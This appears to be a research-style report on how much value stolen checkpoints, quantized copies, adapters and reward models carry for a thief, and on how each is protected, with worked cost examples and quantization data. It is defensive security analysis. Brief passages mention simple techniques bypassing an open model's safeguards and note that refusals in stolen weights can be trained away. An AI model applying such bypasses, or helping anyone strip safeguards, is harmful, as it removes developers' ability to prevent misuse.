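# Checkpoints, smaller copies and training components of frontier AI models: what each is worth to a thief and how each is protected

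## The files a frontier model leaves behind, and why weights are guarded

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers, and the developer then stores them in one or more files. Frontier models are those that match or surpass the most capable models of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to theirs over the internet but keep the weights private, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers usually aim to protect their flagship weights, meaning the full-precision parameters of their most capable finished model.

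Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that almost half of his job went into "thinking about protecting that one file", meaning the file of model weights, then about a terabyte. A developer accumulates hundreds of files that hold some part of the model's value. Closed companies don't publish an inventory of these files, but the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence has done so. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), it released six language models together with 380 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters from various points in training) and 23 quantized builds (smaller copies that store each parameter with fewer bits). The largest model accounts for 68 of the checkpoints. The counts at Anthropic or OpenAI may be quite different, but the stages of work are similar enough for the K2 release to serve as a guide.

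A secondary artifact is any stored file, other than the flagship weights, that carries part of a frontier model's value. Examples include checkpoints, quantized copies, and several kinds of file that cannot be used to generate answers.

### Parameters, and how large a file they make

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, then outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model's parameters, or weights, are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. They start as random values, and training adjusts all of them a little at a time to improve the predictions. Whatever the model has learned is stored in those values. Running the model requires the weights, a description of the architecture (how many layers, how wide, how they connect)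 and enough suitable chips.

The size of the file follows from a simple rule:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The largest K2 model has 379 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common uncompressed figure, they take up 758 gigabytes, which is the size *K2-Horizon* lists. That equals 706 gibibytes, a unit of about 1.07 billion bytes that some tools use. The team's 8-bit build takes 364 gibibytes and its 4-bit build 214. The 4-bit build is more than a quarter of the original size because the team left about 3% of the parameters at 16 bits and stored scaling factors alongside the rest, which brings the average to about 4.8 bits per parameter.

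The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a small selection of its internal blocks. It uses fewer than 24 billion of its 379 billion parameters on any one token, but the file has to contain all of them. File size therefore determines how long a copy takes to move and how much memory it needs, but is a poor guide to what the model can do.

### From pretraining to serving

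Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps, each of which updated the parameters once. During runs of that length, hardware fails and the training loss, a measure of prediction error, sometimes jumps. The K2 engineers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or some 1,800 over pretraining, and rewound the run to an earlier point 40 times. The system deletes older checkpoints to save space but keeps one for evaluation, usually every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job also copies completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, outside the training cluster.

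A checkpoint that can restart a run holds both the weights and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that decides how far each parameter should move. *K2-Horizon* used a common optimizer, AdamW, which maintains two running averages for every parameter, and held its working copy of the weights at 32 bits. If the averages also take 32 bits each, as they usually do, a full checkpoint of the largest model is about 4.5 terabytes, six times the size of the finished 16-bit file. The optimizer's state is convenient but not essential. Between two phases of pretraining, the team discarded it and continued from the weights alone, with a warm-up of 1,000 steps. Old checkpoints can also be used to build later models, as well as serving as backups. The next stage started from an average of four of them.

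That next stage is mid-training, which has no settled definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialized data than pretraining and more data than post-training. In this stage, the K2 team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, reasoning, code and records of software agents at work, and extended the length of text it can handle from 8,000 tokens to 512,000. Developers tend to save a file at each stage of training. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes saving several checkpoints during mid-training and using them both for evaluation and as starting points for later tuning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists separate public weights from after pretraining, after mid-training and after the extension to longer texts, and calls only the last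 of these "base". The term "base model" usually means the model just before post-training.

Post-training turns the base model into a useful product through fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The scorer may be a reward model, a model trained to grade answers. Developers often train reward models on preference data, which records which answers people or models preferred. Anthropic, for example, engages outside workers for what it calls preference selection. The scorer may also be a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. K2's developers used verifiers of three kinds: fixed rules for formatting tasks, checks on the final contents of a database, and language models acting as judges.

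They also produced several large files besides the finished model. Starting from one checkpoint, the team trained five separate experts, for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It then merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes, and finally fine-tuned that model on demonstrations. For some time, five models closely related to the flagship existed alongside it, each able to run without the others.

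Developers evaluate models throughout training, which puts to use files that would otherwise sit idle. In the September 2026 system card that accompanied the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes taking "snapshots" during training and testing several of them. One was an internal "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Evaluators needed it because a model that declines to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test of what it knows about them. Outside testers also examine versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, although they may well do so through an interface and never hold the file.

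Serving the finished flagship model to customers creates more files. Operators load copies of the weights onto many machines. They may use a quantized copy, which needs less memory, or pair the flagship with a draft model, a small, fast model that proposes tokens for the flagship to accept or reject. They may also use an adapter, a small set of added parameters that works with only one particular model and can change that model's behaviour or speed it up. *K2-Horizon* includes adapters that make a 7-billion-parameter model up to 2.2 times faster without a separate draft model. For cheaper products, a developer may train smaller versions of the flagship or distil it, which means training a student model on the flagship's outputs.

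Few of these files have an obvious point at which they should be deleted. A milestone checkpoint may be useful to researchers for years. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons concern users, research and the possible welfare of models. For a security team, the commitment also means a growing archive of former flagship models to protect.

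### Why theft of weights matters

The standard account is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report argues that weights combine all the expensive inputs to a model: computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and, besides the weights, needs only the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Running the model doesn't require exotic hardware, since one server of the type that trained K2-Horizon, with eight graphics processors of 141 gigabytes each, has enough memory to hold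 the 758-gigabyte file.

A thief who runs stolen weights also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that serves its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and add restrictions quickly. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer who publishes weights loses the ability to revoke access, update guardrails or prevent misuse. A developer whose weights are stolen loses the same abilities.

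Many of a model's safeguards are separate from its weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. In an earlier generation, Fable 5, those safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that detect certain topics and then block the request or pass it to an older model. Someone who copied the weights would not have the classifiers. The copy would still include the refusals the model learned in training, but the developer could no longer prevent the holder from training them away.

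In the June 2026 system card for that earlier generation, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic added that it did not believe such states were prioritizing the attempt.

Some people doubt that guarding weights achieves much. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late", since capable open models were already available and people knew how to train more. A Stanford policy brief quoted in the same article found little evidence that open models add risk beyond what closed models and older technologies already pose. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day were not the main worry. RAND's researchers likewise see no value in securing copies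 of a model that is already public. The case for secrecy therefore depends on the flagship being better than the best model anyone can download, and the same test applies to each secondary artifact. A stolen file that performs no better than a free one is worth little as a working model, though it may still reveal something about its developer's methods.

### RAND's security levels, and its advice on copies

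RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that a system can probably withstand:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states.

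In 2024 the researchers did not consider SL5 achievable yet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker also said that no company states its level publicly.

At SL2, the scheme already says a developer should move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, because many other protections depend on this. SL3 adds dedicated devices and software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, even for authorized users. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave, known as egress limits. At SL5, weights that are not in production use are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, repeats the basic advice to encrypt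 weights, restrict access to them by role, and store them on secure servers, never on local devices.

The experts disagreed about the harder measures. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Some called egress limits incredibly useful, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Reducing the number of copies was less contentious. The report lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft and warns that one such copy can undo an otherwise comprehensively protected system.

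RAND's argument for concentrating on weights applies only partly to secondary artifacts. One reason it gave is that weights are large, terabytes in some cases, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. That is true of a full training checkpoint, less so of a 4-bit copy under a third of the flagship's size, and hardly at all of an adapter. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with techniques and design know-how, which have no single file to guard. They are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of them away. Preference data and verifiers fall somewhere between weights and know-how, since they are files, but much of their value lies in what someone can learn from them about method.

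The table gives each file's size as a share of the flagship's 16-bit file. The percentages attributed to K2-Horizon are derived from its published figures, and the others are rules of thumb. A file's worth depends less on its size than on its recovery cost, which is what it would cost the holder to reach the flagship's capability.

| Artifact | What it is | Typical size relative to the flagship | Runs alone? |
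|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | Parameters plus the optimizer's state, for restarting a run | About 600%, with everything at 32 bits | Yes, after conversion |
| Weights-only checkpoint | Parameters at one point in training | 100% | Yes, at the ability reached by then |
| Base model | The model just before post-training | 100% | Yes, though it follows instructions less reliably |
| Quantized copy | The same model with fewer bits per parameter | 52% at 8 bits and 30% at 4 bits (K2-Horizon) | Yes |
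| Distilled model | A student trained on the flagship's outputs | The developer's choice, often a tenth or less | Yes |
| Smaller sibling | A smaller model from the same family | 0.3% to 10% (K2-Horizon) | Yes |
| Helpful-only version or domain expert | The flagship or a near relative, tuned for internal use | 100%, or far less if stored as an adapter | Yes, unless stored as an adapter |
| Adapter | Added parameters that fit one model | Around 1% or less | No |
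| Draft model | A small model that proposes tokens to the flagship | A few per cent or less | Yes if it is a separate model, no if it is an add-on to the flagship |
| Reward model | A model that scores answers | Anything from a few per cent to 100% | Yes, but it usually gives only scores |
| Verifier | A program or model that checks answers | Negligible for a program; about a third by parameter count for one K2-Horizon judge | Yes, as a checker |
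| Preference data | Records of which answers people or models judged better | About 1% for a million records of 10 kilobytes | No |

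## How to measure what a stolen file is worth

A security team can measure the worth of a stolen file in at least four ways:

- the share of the flagship's benchmark performance that the file keeps
- the recovery cost it saves, in money and time
- whether it crosses a dangerous-capability threshold by itself, for instance by giving real help with a biological weapon
- how fast its value decays

These measures often give different results. A small distilled model may score nearly as well as the flagship yet save a thief very little, because the thief could have bought similar answers through an ordinary account. A reward model usually can't write an answer, but it may save months of work. An old model may have no commercial value but still be able to help with a cyberattack.

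### Why benchmark percentages mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Dividing the file's score by the flagship's is an easy way to compare them, but the resulting percentage is easy to misread, mainly because most tests contain many questions that every good model now gets right. Suppose a test has 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The flagship correctly answers 99% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, for 95.1% overall. A degraded copy answers 98.5% and 40%, for 92.7%. The copy keeps 97% of the flagship's score but correctly answers a third fewer of the hard questions, and the ability to answer those is probably why someone would steal a flagship instead of downloading a free model.

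Small differences in accuracy matter more on long tasks. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. A flagship that gets 99.5% of steps right would complete 95% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 200-step tasks, while a copy that gets 99% right would complete 90% and 13%. Real models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the true gap may be smaller, but a test made of short questions wouldn't reveal it.

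Comparisons between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones show something similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so it did only as well overall as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long test as weaker evidence because it has few such tests, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill or the ability to sustain a plan. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both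 handle tasks of under eight hours, and that the difference appears on tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

Public tests can also overstate a model's ability, since its developer may have trained it on the questions or tuned it for them. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. Open models trail by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten months on the private ones.

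Some scores can't be converted into percentages of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index that has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. GPT-5.5 scores 158 and GPT-5 scores 150. Dividing the scores would give GPT-5 95% of GPT-5.5's capability, but the same method would give the original GPT-4 of March 2023 80%, which is implausibly high. Multiple-choice tests have a related problem, since a model that guesses at random among four options scores 25%.

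Benchmarks are still useful if a security team picks tests the flagship has not yet mastered and reports the hardest and longest tasks separately. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares open and closed models in each era on the benchmarks that mattered then, because a single fixed set would give a misleading measure of the gap. Models that top an index may still fall short in practice. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including the two that led the group's index, met its standard for its own employees on real tasks.

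### Recovery cost and the share of value carried

Recovery cost turns the question from what a file can do today into what its holder would still have to spend. It leads to a simple formula:

share of value carried = 1 − (recovery cost with the file ÷ recovery cost without it)

The flagship weights have a share of 1, because whoever holds them has nothing left to recover. A file that saves its holder nothing has a share of 0. The share can't be negative, because the holder can ignore the file.

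Both costs are for the cheapest route available to a particular holder, and they should include staff, data, chips, failed experiments and time. A rich company and a state that is short of chips will therefore value the same file differently.

The recovery cost without the file is the easier of the two to get wrong. The developer's own spending would overstate it, because a competitor does not have to repeat all the developer's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at close to $10 billion for July to September 2026, though that total isn't the price of one model. A competitor can instead download the best open-weight model and improve it. It can also pay for the flagship like any other customer and, where it can evade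 the developer's rules and monitoring, train on the answers. The estimate has to include both options, or the stolen file's value will include capability that anyone can get for free or for the price of an account.

Paid access is only a partial substitute for stolen files because the developer can refuse requests and close accounts. An account is therefore worth much less to someone who wants help with an attack than to someone who wants cheap software. Outsiders can't buy access to an unreleased flagship at all, so its files may account for a larger share of the model's value before launch than after.

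The formula leaves out running costs because they arise with or without the stolen file, but they limit how much a thief who wants to run the model at scale gains. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which the computing power used in training stops growing while the amount used to answer each request rises 100-fold. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training, not the cost of answering requests. If reaching the flagship's capability costs $400 million and running it at scale costs another $400 million, even a perfect copy of the weights saves only half the total.

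### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has spent $1 billion on its flagship. A competitor could match it for $400 million by starting from the best open-weight model and buying answers from the flagship, so $400 million is the recovery cost without any stolen file. No open-weight model can yet do the dangerous task in the last column.

| Stolen file | Flagship's benchmark score kept | Recovery cost with the file | Saving | Share of value carried | Can do the dangerous task alone? |
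|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 60% | $120 million | $280 million | 70% | Yes, after light tuning |
| Distilled model | 92% | $360 million | $40 million | 10% | Yes |
| Reward model | None, as it writes no answers | $340 million | $60 million | 15% | No |

The base checkpoint scores worse than the distilled model because it follows instructions poorly, but its holder can skip pretraining and only has to pay for post-training. The distilled model is too small for further training to turn it into the flagship. A competitor would mainly use it as a cheap source of answers to train on, and could buy better ones from the flagship. The reward model saves some of the work of collecting preferences and grading answers.

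If the auditor used the developer's $1 billion as the cost without the file, the distilled model would appear to carry 64% of the value and the reward model 66%. Even an empty file would appear to carry 60%, because the competitor can reach the flagship for $400 million without a stolen file.

The shares also can't simply be added together. A thief with both the base checkpoint and the reward model might need a further $80 million, which makes their joint share 80%, while adding the two rows would give 85%. Two checkpoints from the same week of training are worth barely more than one. Other files, such as an adapter and the model it fits, may be worth more together than separately. It therefore makes sense to value the files on one system both individually and as a set.

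Outsiders would have to guess most of these inputs. A developer has records of what its own post-training cost but doesn't know how much a competitor would waste in repeating it, so a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the holder of the base checkpoint actually needed $200 million, the share would fall from 70% to 50%.

### Crossing a threshold alone

The distilled model has the smallest share of value in the table, yet it can do the dangerous task. A threshold tests a model's absolute capability rather than how close it comes to the flagship, so a model with a tenth of the flagship's commercial value may pass it.

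The test has to reflect what a thief would do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a thief faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain a developer. A checkpoint that refuses every dangerous request as stored hasn't passed a safety test until someone has also tested it with the refusals trained away.

A closed model's files are worth less to a thief when open-weight models can do similar things. When GLM-5.2 came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American ones, so a thief could still gain a lot from a closed model's files. Three months later that gain had shrunk. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model is strong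 at building complete cyber exploits, as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview was five months earlier. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

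### How fast value decays

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

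*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates a decline of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a decline of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and only about 3-fold on another. All these figures are for the cost of running a model, so they measure how fast the market price of its answers falls and are only a rough guide to recovery cost. For the cost of training a model to a fixed level, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* uses a decline of about 4-fold a year.

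The progress of open-weight models bears more directly on recovery cost. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. By this count, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, since no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own estimates, which differ by subject.

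| Comparison | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
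| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

If a stolen file performs like today's best public model, a free model will probably match it within three to ten months, depending on the task. The file keeps its lead until someone publishes a comparable model, then loses most of it at once. The three-to-ten-month range is measured against released models. Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so files from an unreleased model could stay ahead for longer.

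The money a stolen file saves the thief can fall much faster than the share of value the file carries. Suppose that six months after the theft in the worked example, a new open model cuts the recovery cost without the file from $400 million to $150 million, and cheaper post-training cuts the cost with the base checkpoint from $120 million to $60 million. The checkpoint's share falls only from 70% to 60%, but the saving falls from $280 million to $90 million. Most of that decline would not show up in an audit that records only the share.

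### Dangerous capabilities may not decay

One objection is that a model's danger doesn't rise and fall with its commercial value. Commercial value depends on what competitors offer, but a model that can help someone make a weapon today will be just as able to do so in 2030. AISI regards the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model's weights as permanent because nobody can recall the copies, and the same is true of stolen weights.

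The objection is right about the file but leaves out the timing of the theft. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, a stolen one adds little to what attackers already have, even though the world is no safer. Defences can also improve before then. AISI describes the time it takes open models to catch up as time for defenders to prepare, and Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief who steals such a model during that period gets it while many of the vulnerabilities are still unfixed, so in cybersecurity the first months matter most.

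Repairs take time to reach users, however, and can help attackers. Researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defending against biological threats is harder still, since vaccines and disease surveillance take far longer to put in place than a software patch. To judge when a file with dangerous biological capabilities has become harmless, a developer would need to test whether public models can now do the same thing, and whether defences against it are in place. The file's age and the price of benchmark scores are almost no help in judging this.

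## Quantized copies

Developers make quantized copies because a smaller model needs less hardware and usually answers faster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, has 671 billion parameters. They take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which is too much for a typical machine with eight graphics processors. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested a version with roughly 4 bits per parameter. It takes up 377 gigabytes, which leaves room on the same machine for a 32,000-token conversation.

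Protecting a quantized copy less strictly than the original makes sense only if the information lost in quantization matters to a thief.

### Rounding a row of weights

A 4-bit code can take only 16 different values, while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. The usual method cuts each row of weights into groups, often of 128, and gives every group its own set of evenly spaced levels. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, define the gap between levels, known as the step size or scale, as

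s = (largest weight − smallest weight) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right On Q*, write the rounding itself as

code = round(w ÷ s) + z, limited to the range from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1

restored weight = s × (code − z)

Here w is the original weight, and the zero point z is a whole number that shifts the codes so that the lowest is 0. The file stores the codes, plus one scale and one zero point for each group.

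If a group of eight weights runs from −0.31 to 0.44, the step size at 4 bits is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05 and the zero point is 6.

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.31 | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.31 | 0.18 |
| Code | 8 | 5 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Restored weight | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

No weight changes by more than 0.02. At 2 bits, the same group has only four levels (−0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.50), and the largest error rises to 0.12. The scales and zero points also take up space, so a "4-bit" file with a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point for each group of 128 weights averages 4.16 bits per parameter.

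A single unusually large weight, or outlier, can make a whole group less precise. If the 0.44 in the example were 4.19, the step size would grow from 0.05 to 0.30. Three of the other seven weights would become zero, and the remaining four would each become 0.30 or −0.30.

Engineers can reduce the effect of outliers by using smaller groups, so that each outlier affects fewer neighbours, or by rotating the weights, which spreads an outlier over many of them. They can also keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that uses groups of 16 and stores selected layers at 8 or 16 bits. The resulting "4-bit" model averages 4.98 bits per parameter, close to the 4.8 of the largest K2 model's 4-bit build.

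### Calibration and training for low precision

Plain rounding treats every weight as equally important. Calibration improves on this by running sample text through the model and choosing codes that keep the outputs close to the original's. Two early methods, GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023), are still common points of comparison. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those it hasn't yet rounded to cancel the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest inputs and rescales them so that rounding changes the output less. Liu and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the two.

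Calibration can greatly affect how well a quantized copy performs. When Zheng and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to 3 bits, plain rounding lowered its average score on nine tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following from 81.8 to 18.4. A calibration method that also adjusts the weights block by block lowered it only to 75.6.

Quantization can also take little time and hardware. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's engineers used software that estimates how sensitive each operation is to lower precision and sets its precision accordingly, with an average of 4.75 bits per parameter. The conversion took less than two hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, and the result kept a median of 99.8% of the original's accuracy. Anyone who can read the flagship weights could therefore make a good 4-bit copy in an afternoon, whether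 or not the developer keeps an official one.

Below about 4 bits, developers often turn to quantization-aware training. The training system stores every weight at high precision but uses rounded weights to make predictions. It applies each correction to the high-precision weights, which gradually settle at values that still work after rounding. Zheng and colleagues have the low-bit model write its own answers and train it to match the probabilities that the full-precision original assigns to each token. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 75.6 to 79.2 at 3 bits, and from 50.1 to 70.7 at 2 bits, in 300 training steps.

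The original model is important to that recovery. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compares, at 3 bits, learning from a full-precision teacher with ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. Learning from the teacher gave smaller losses on both models tested, and the advantage was much larger for the one that had been through reinforcement learning. A thief who holds only a badly damaged copy lacks the full-precision teacher that the developer has. Paid access to the flagship would give the thief its text but usually not its full probabilities.

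### How much ability survives

Models lose almost no performance when quantized to 8 bits. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and with the best quantization method for each, every model lost less than one point on average. The 8-bit version of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* scores within 0.7 points of the 16-bit version on every benchmark.

The table gives average scores at different bit widths. Whole-number widths are nominal and leave out the scales, while decimal widths are true averages over the file. DeepSeek's original models use 8 bits, so their "original" scores are for 8 bits.

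| Bits | Model and method | Original score | Quantized score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | K2-Horizon, 32 billion parameters | 89.5 | 89.6 | *K2-Horizon* |
| 4.8 | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 85.8 | 85.2 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 4 | Qwen distilled from R1, 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| 3.6 | DeepSeek-R1, selective 3-bit | 85.8 | 85.5 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 3 | Qwen distilled from R1, 32 billion | 74.5 | 71.3 | Liu and colleagues |
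| 3 | Qwen3-8B, retrained | 81.8 | 79.2 | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2.9 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion, standard 2-bit | 75.5 | 68.7 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 2.7 | DeepSeek-R1, selective 2-bit | 85.8 | 85.0 | Zhao and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, retrained | 81.8 | 70.7 | Zheng and colleagues |
| 2 | Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | 81.8 | 2.9 | Zheng and colleagues |

The studies use different tests, so scores can be compared only within a row or between rows for the same model and source. Differences of less than a point mean little. DeepSeek-R1's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, varied by several points between repeated runs.

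Even the small loss at 4 bits may come from how an operator runs the file. A model also computes activations, which are intermediate numbers for each token, and some chips run faster if these have only 4 bits too. The K2 team compared three versions of its largest model that had the same 4-bit weights but activations of different precision. The loss disappeared when the activations had 8 or 16 bits. A thief who cared more about quality than speed could also use 8-bit or 16-bit activations.

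Below 4 bits, the quantization method matters as much as the number of bits. Zhao and colleagues designed a 3-bit scheme for DeepSeek-R1 that gives extra bits to a few critical layers. The resulting copy lost 0.3% of the average score, while a standard 3-bit file lost 1.8% despite being 17 gigabytes larger. The 2.7-bit copy of R1 in the table, which also allocates its bits selectively, lost about 1%. The standard 2.9-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 lost 9%, but this comparison is only suggestive because the models are different.

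Labels can also be misleading. Two of the studies tested the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at "3 bits", and it lost 0.7% in one and more than 3 points in the other. Much of the gap is probably because the first study used a mixed format (3.8 bits on average when applied to R1), while the second stayed close to 3. An inventory that records only "3-bit" doesn't give an auditor enough information.

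### Where the losses concentrate

Quantization degrades hard reasoning first. When Zheng and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, its score fell only from 95.7% to 93.5% on school-level word problems, but from 71.9% to 44.1% on AIME problems. DeepSeek-V3's scores at 2.9 bits also fell less on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (from 88.1% to 84.3%), than on AIME (from 38.3% to 15.4%). Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long solution, as in the earlier calculation for tasks of 10 and 200 steps.

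*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) identified two main ways that the written reasoning of two Qwen3 models breaks down at 2 bits. The model sometimes can't find a path to the solution or fails to commit to an answer. Small models at 2 bits also repeat themselves, often until they reach the length limit.

Quantization lowers the scores of smaller models more. The 4-bit builds of the 32-billion-parameter K2 model match the original on short tests, while the 7-billion build loses 2.1 points and the 3.7-billion build 6.9. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested several 3-bit methods in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. Depending on the method, the average reasoning score fell by 5 to 27 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 0 to 10 for a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. They used only 100 questions per test, and 30 for AIME, so the individual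 figures are rough. The trend still suggests that a flagship model with hundreds of billions of parameters would tolerate quantization better than most of the models in published studies.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, may make a model lose more accuracy when it is quantized. In tests by Liu and colleagues, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME problems at 3 bits, while a model of the same size that learned from another model's answers lost 10. That is only one pair of models, and DeepSeek-R1, which also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost very little at 2.7 bits.

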